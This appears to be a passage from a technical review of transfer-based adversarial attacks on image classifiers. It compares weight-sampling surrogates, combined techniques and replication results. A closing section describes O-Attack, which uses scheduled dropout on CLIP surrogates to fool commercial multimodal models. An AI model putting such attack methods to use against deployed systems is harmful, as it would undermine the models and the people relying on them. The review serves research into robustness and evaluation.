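Some additions lowered success, though only in the L2 attack. Momentum lowered it on all five targets, for cSGLD and for the ordinary network alike, so the weight samples are not the cause. The skip gradient method had mixed effects on cSGLD:

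| Target | L2, cSGLD | L2, with skip gradient method | L∞, cSGLD | L∞, with skip gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.83% | 83.17% | 78.71% | 81.37% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 74.73% | 72.79% | 65.11% | 69.88% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.45% | 66.19% | 61.49% | 65.20% |
| MNASNet | 60.14% | 71.71% | 51.81% | 71.68% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 39.71% | 52.66% | 31.11% | 52.15% |

In both norms, the gains were far larger on the two mobile networks than on the other three targets. The gradient through the residual modules may contain details that a ResNet-50 shares with similar networks but not with mobile ones. Averaging over weight samples already removes some of what is specific to a single network, so reducing the residual gradient further could discard information that helps against similar targets.

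### When the gains add up

A technique usually raises the success rate by fewer percentage points with a strong surrogate than with a weak one, partly because fewer failures remain. In the L∞ attack, input diversity added 26 points with one network and 19 with cSGLD. But it removed 37% of the failures with one network and 44% with cSGLD, so by that measure it was at least as useful with weight samples.

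The follow-up by Li and colleagues gives a clearer test because success on its six newer targets stayed well below 100%.

| ResNet-50 surrogate | I-FGSM | With input diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 9.3% | 23.0% | 13.7 points |
| Fine-tuned, weight samples only | 30.7% | 51.1% | 20.4 points |
| Fine-tuned, weight samples and image noise | 59.7% | 65.4% | 5.7 points |

Random resizing helped more with the weight-only surrogate than with the original network, so weight samples and resizing reinforced each other. When both the surrogate and the attack already accounted for image noise, resizing added little, even though about 40% of the attacks still failed. Resizing and image noise both make the attack less dependent on exact pixel positions and values, so their benefits overlap.

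Other techniques also helped less when the method already used image noise. ILA++, which strengthens the change that an attack makes to the network's internal features, raised the weight-only method's average over all ten targets from 56.06% to 68.88%. It raised the average of the version with image noise by much less, from 75.20% to 77.47%. Adding image noise also shrank the gains from momentum and the skip gradient method from about four points each to less than one.

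Li and colleagues write that combining their method with other attacks improved transfer to all targets, but the reported results include some losses, all of at most two points. For the version with image noise, all five techniques they tried lowered success on ConvNeXt-B, from 64.28% to between 62.46% and 63.40%. In the first paper, LinBP, which treats some nonlinear layers as linear in the backward pass, lowered success on four of the ten targets while raising the average from 91.33% to 92.06%.

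Image transformations can also interfere with one another without weight sampling. In their benchmark, Li and colleagues searched for the best combination of transformations and optimizers over ten surrogates. The strongest attack left the targets with an average accuracy of 42.42%. Adding random scaling weakened the attack slightly, raising accuracy to 43.12%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.11%.

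### Reruns by other groups

The best-supported result is the large gain from *LGV*. Gubri and colleagues reported that it raised success on ResNet-152 from 29.6% to 85.5%. In their first paper, Li and colleagues reran it with a different budget and different images, and success rose from 29.18% to 80.38%.

Two independent benchmarks also provide some support for Bayesian fine-tuning with weight samples only. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it was the best ensemble attack, although DRA did better. In *BlackboxBench*, which compares 30 transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, it was the best method for targeted attacks, which neither Bayesian paper tested. The best method for untargeted attacks was SIA, which uses no weight samples.

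The ten-step rerun by Liu and colleagues (2026) gave far smaller gains. Three of their targets have the same names as targets in the first Bayesian paper, and the starting rates are almost equal.

| Target | Original paper: ordinary surrogate | Original paper: Bayesian fine-tuning | 2026 rerun: ordinary surrogate | 2026 rerun: Bayesian fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 37.90% | 97.49% | 36.58% | 57.22% |
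| SENet | 17.66% | 85.41% | 16.84% | 20.40% |
| PNASNet | 12.80% | 77.60% | 13.28% | 14.04% |

On PNASNet, the gain shrank from 65 points to less than one. Fewer steps alone are unlikely to explain such a difference. Liu and colleagues name Inception-v3 as the method's "ensemble model", although the original attack needs only a ResNet-50, so they may have set up the attack differently. They do not state the perturbation budget.

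The ranking of methods also changed. In the rerun, the skip gradient method on an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 21.5%, ahead of Bayesian fine-tuning at 16.4%. In the follow-up paper, Bayesian fine-tuning was ahead, at 56.06% to 38.35%. Ghost Networks raised the average by only 1.4 points, from 13.4% to 14.8%, whereas they had added 11 points to one network in the L∞ tests by Gubri and colleagues.

Combinations with input diversity also gave conflicting results. With input diversity alone, Bayesian fine-tuning lowered success on nine of the ten targets and reduced the average from 27.7% to 21.4%. When momentum was added, the average rose, but success on the three transformers still fell slightly, from 27.60% to 26.50%. The follow-up, however, had reported a rise from 44.47% to 70.19% with input diversity.

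The rerun does agree with the original work on defended targets. On three adversarially trained networks, Bayesian fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate only from 8.4% to 9.2%, while DRA reached 22.9%.

No other group seems to have rerun cSGLD or the version of Bayesian fine-tuning with image noise. The latter's results, including the 85.04% against smoothing, therefore come from one group's experiments.

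Test conditions can also make transfer look easier than it is in practice. When Li and colleagues added the resizing and cropping that targets normally apply to their inputs, average success for I-FGSM fell from 13.84% to 12.21%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that tests with a single ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate can overestimate transfer, because the choice of surrogate alone can produce high success rates. Most of the fine-tuning results come from such tests.

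### Attacks on multimodal models

Random changes to the surrogate have also been used in attacks on large models that process both images and text. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) presents O-Attack, which applies random dropout to three CLIP surrogates to attack current commercial-scale multimodal models. The best version gradually raises the maximum dropout rate during the attack, from 0.10 to 0.15 for the largest surrogate and from 0.05 to 0.10 for the two smaller ones.

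This schedule gave a success rate of 81.4%, while other rising or falling schedules gave between 72.7% and 75.8%. Too much randomness evidently harms the surrogate here, as it does with Gaussian noise and random masks. The comparison shows the effect of the schedule, but not how much dropout itself contributes. Increasing the number of random views of the image from three to ten also raised success, from 71.7% to 81.4%. With ten views, the attack took about 245 seconds per image.

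O-Attack's dropout is closer to Ghost Networks than to posterior sampling, because the attacker sets the dropout strength by hand. No published work appears to have tested surrogates from cSGLD, SWAG or Bayesian fine-tuning against such multimodal models.
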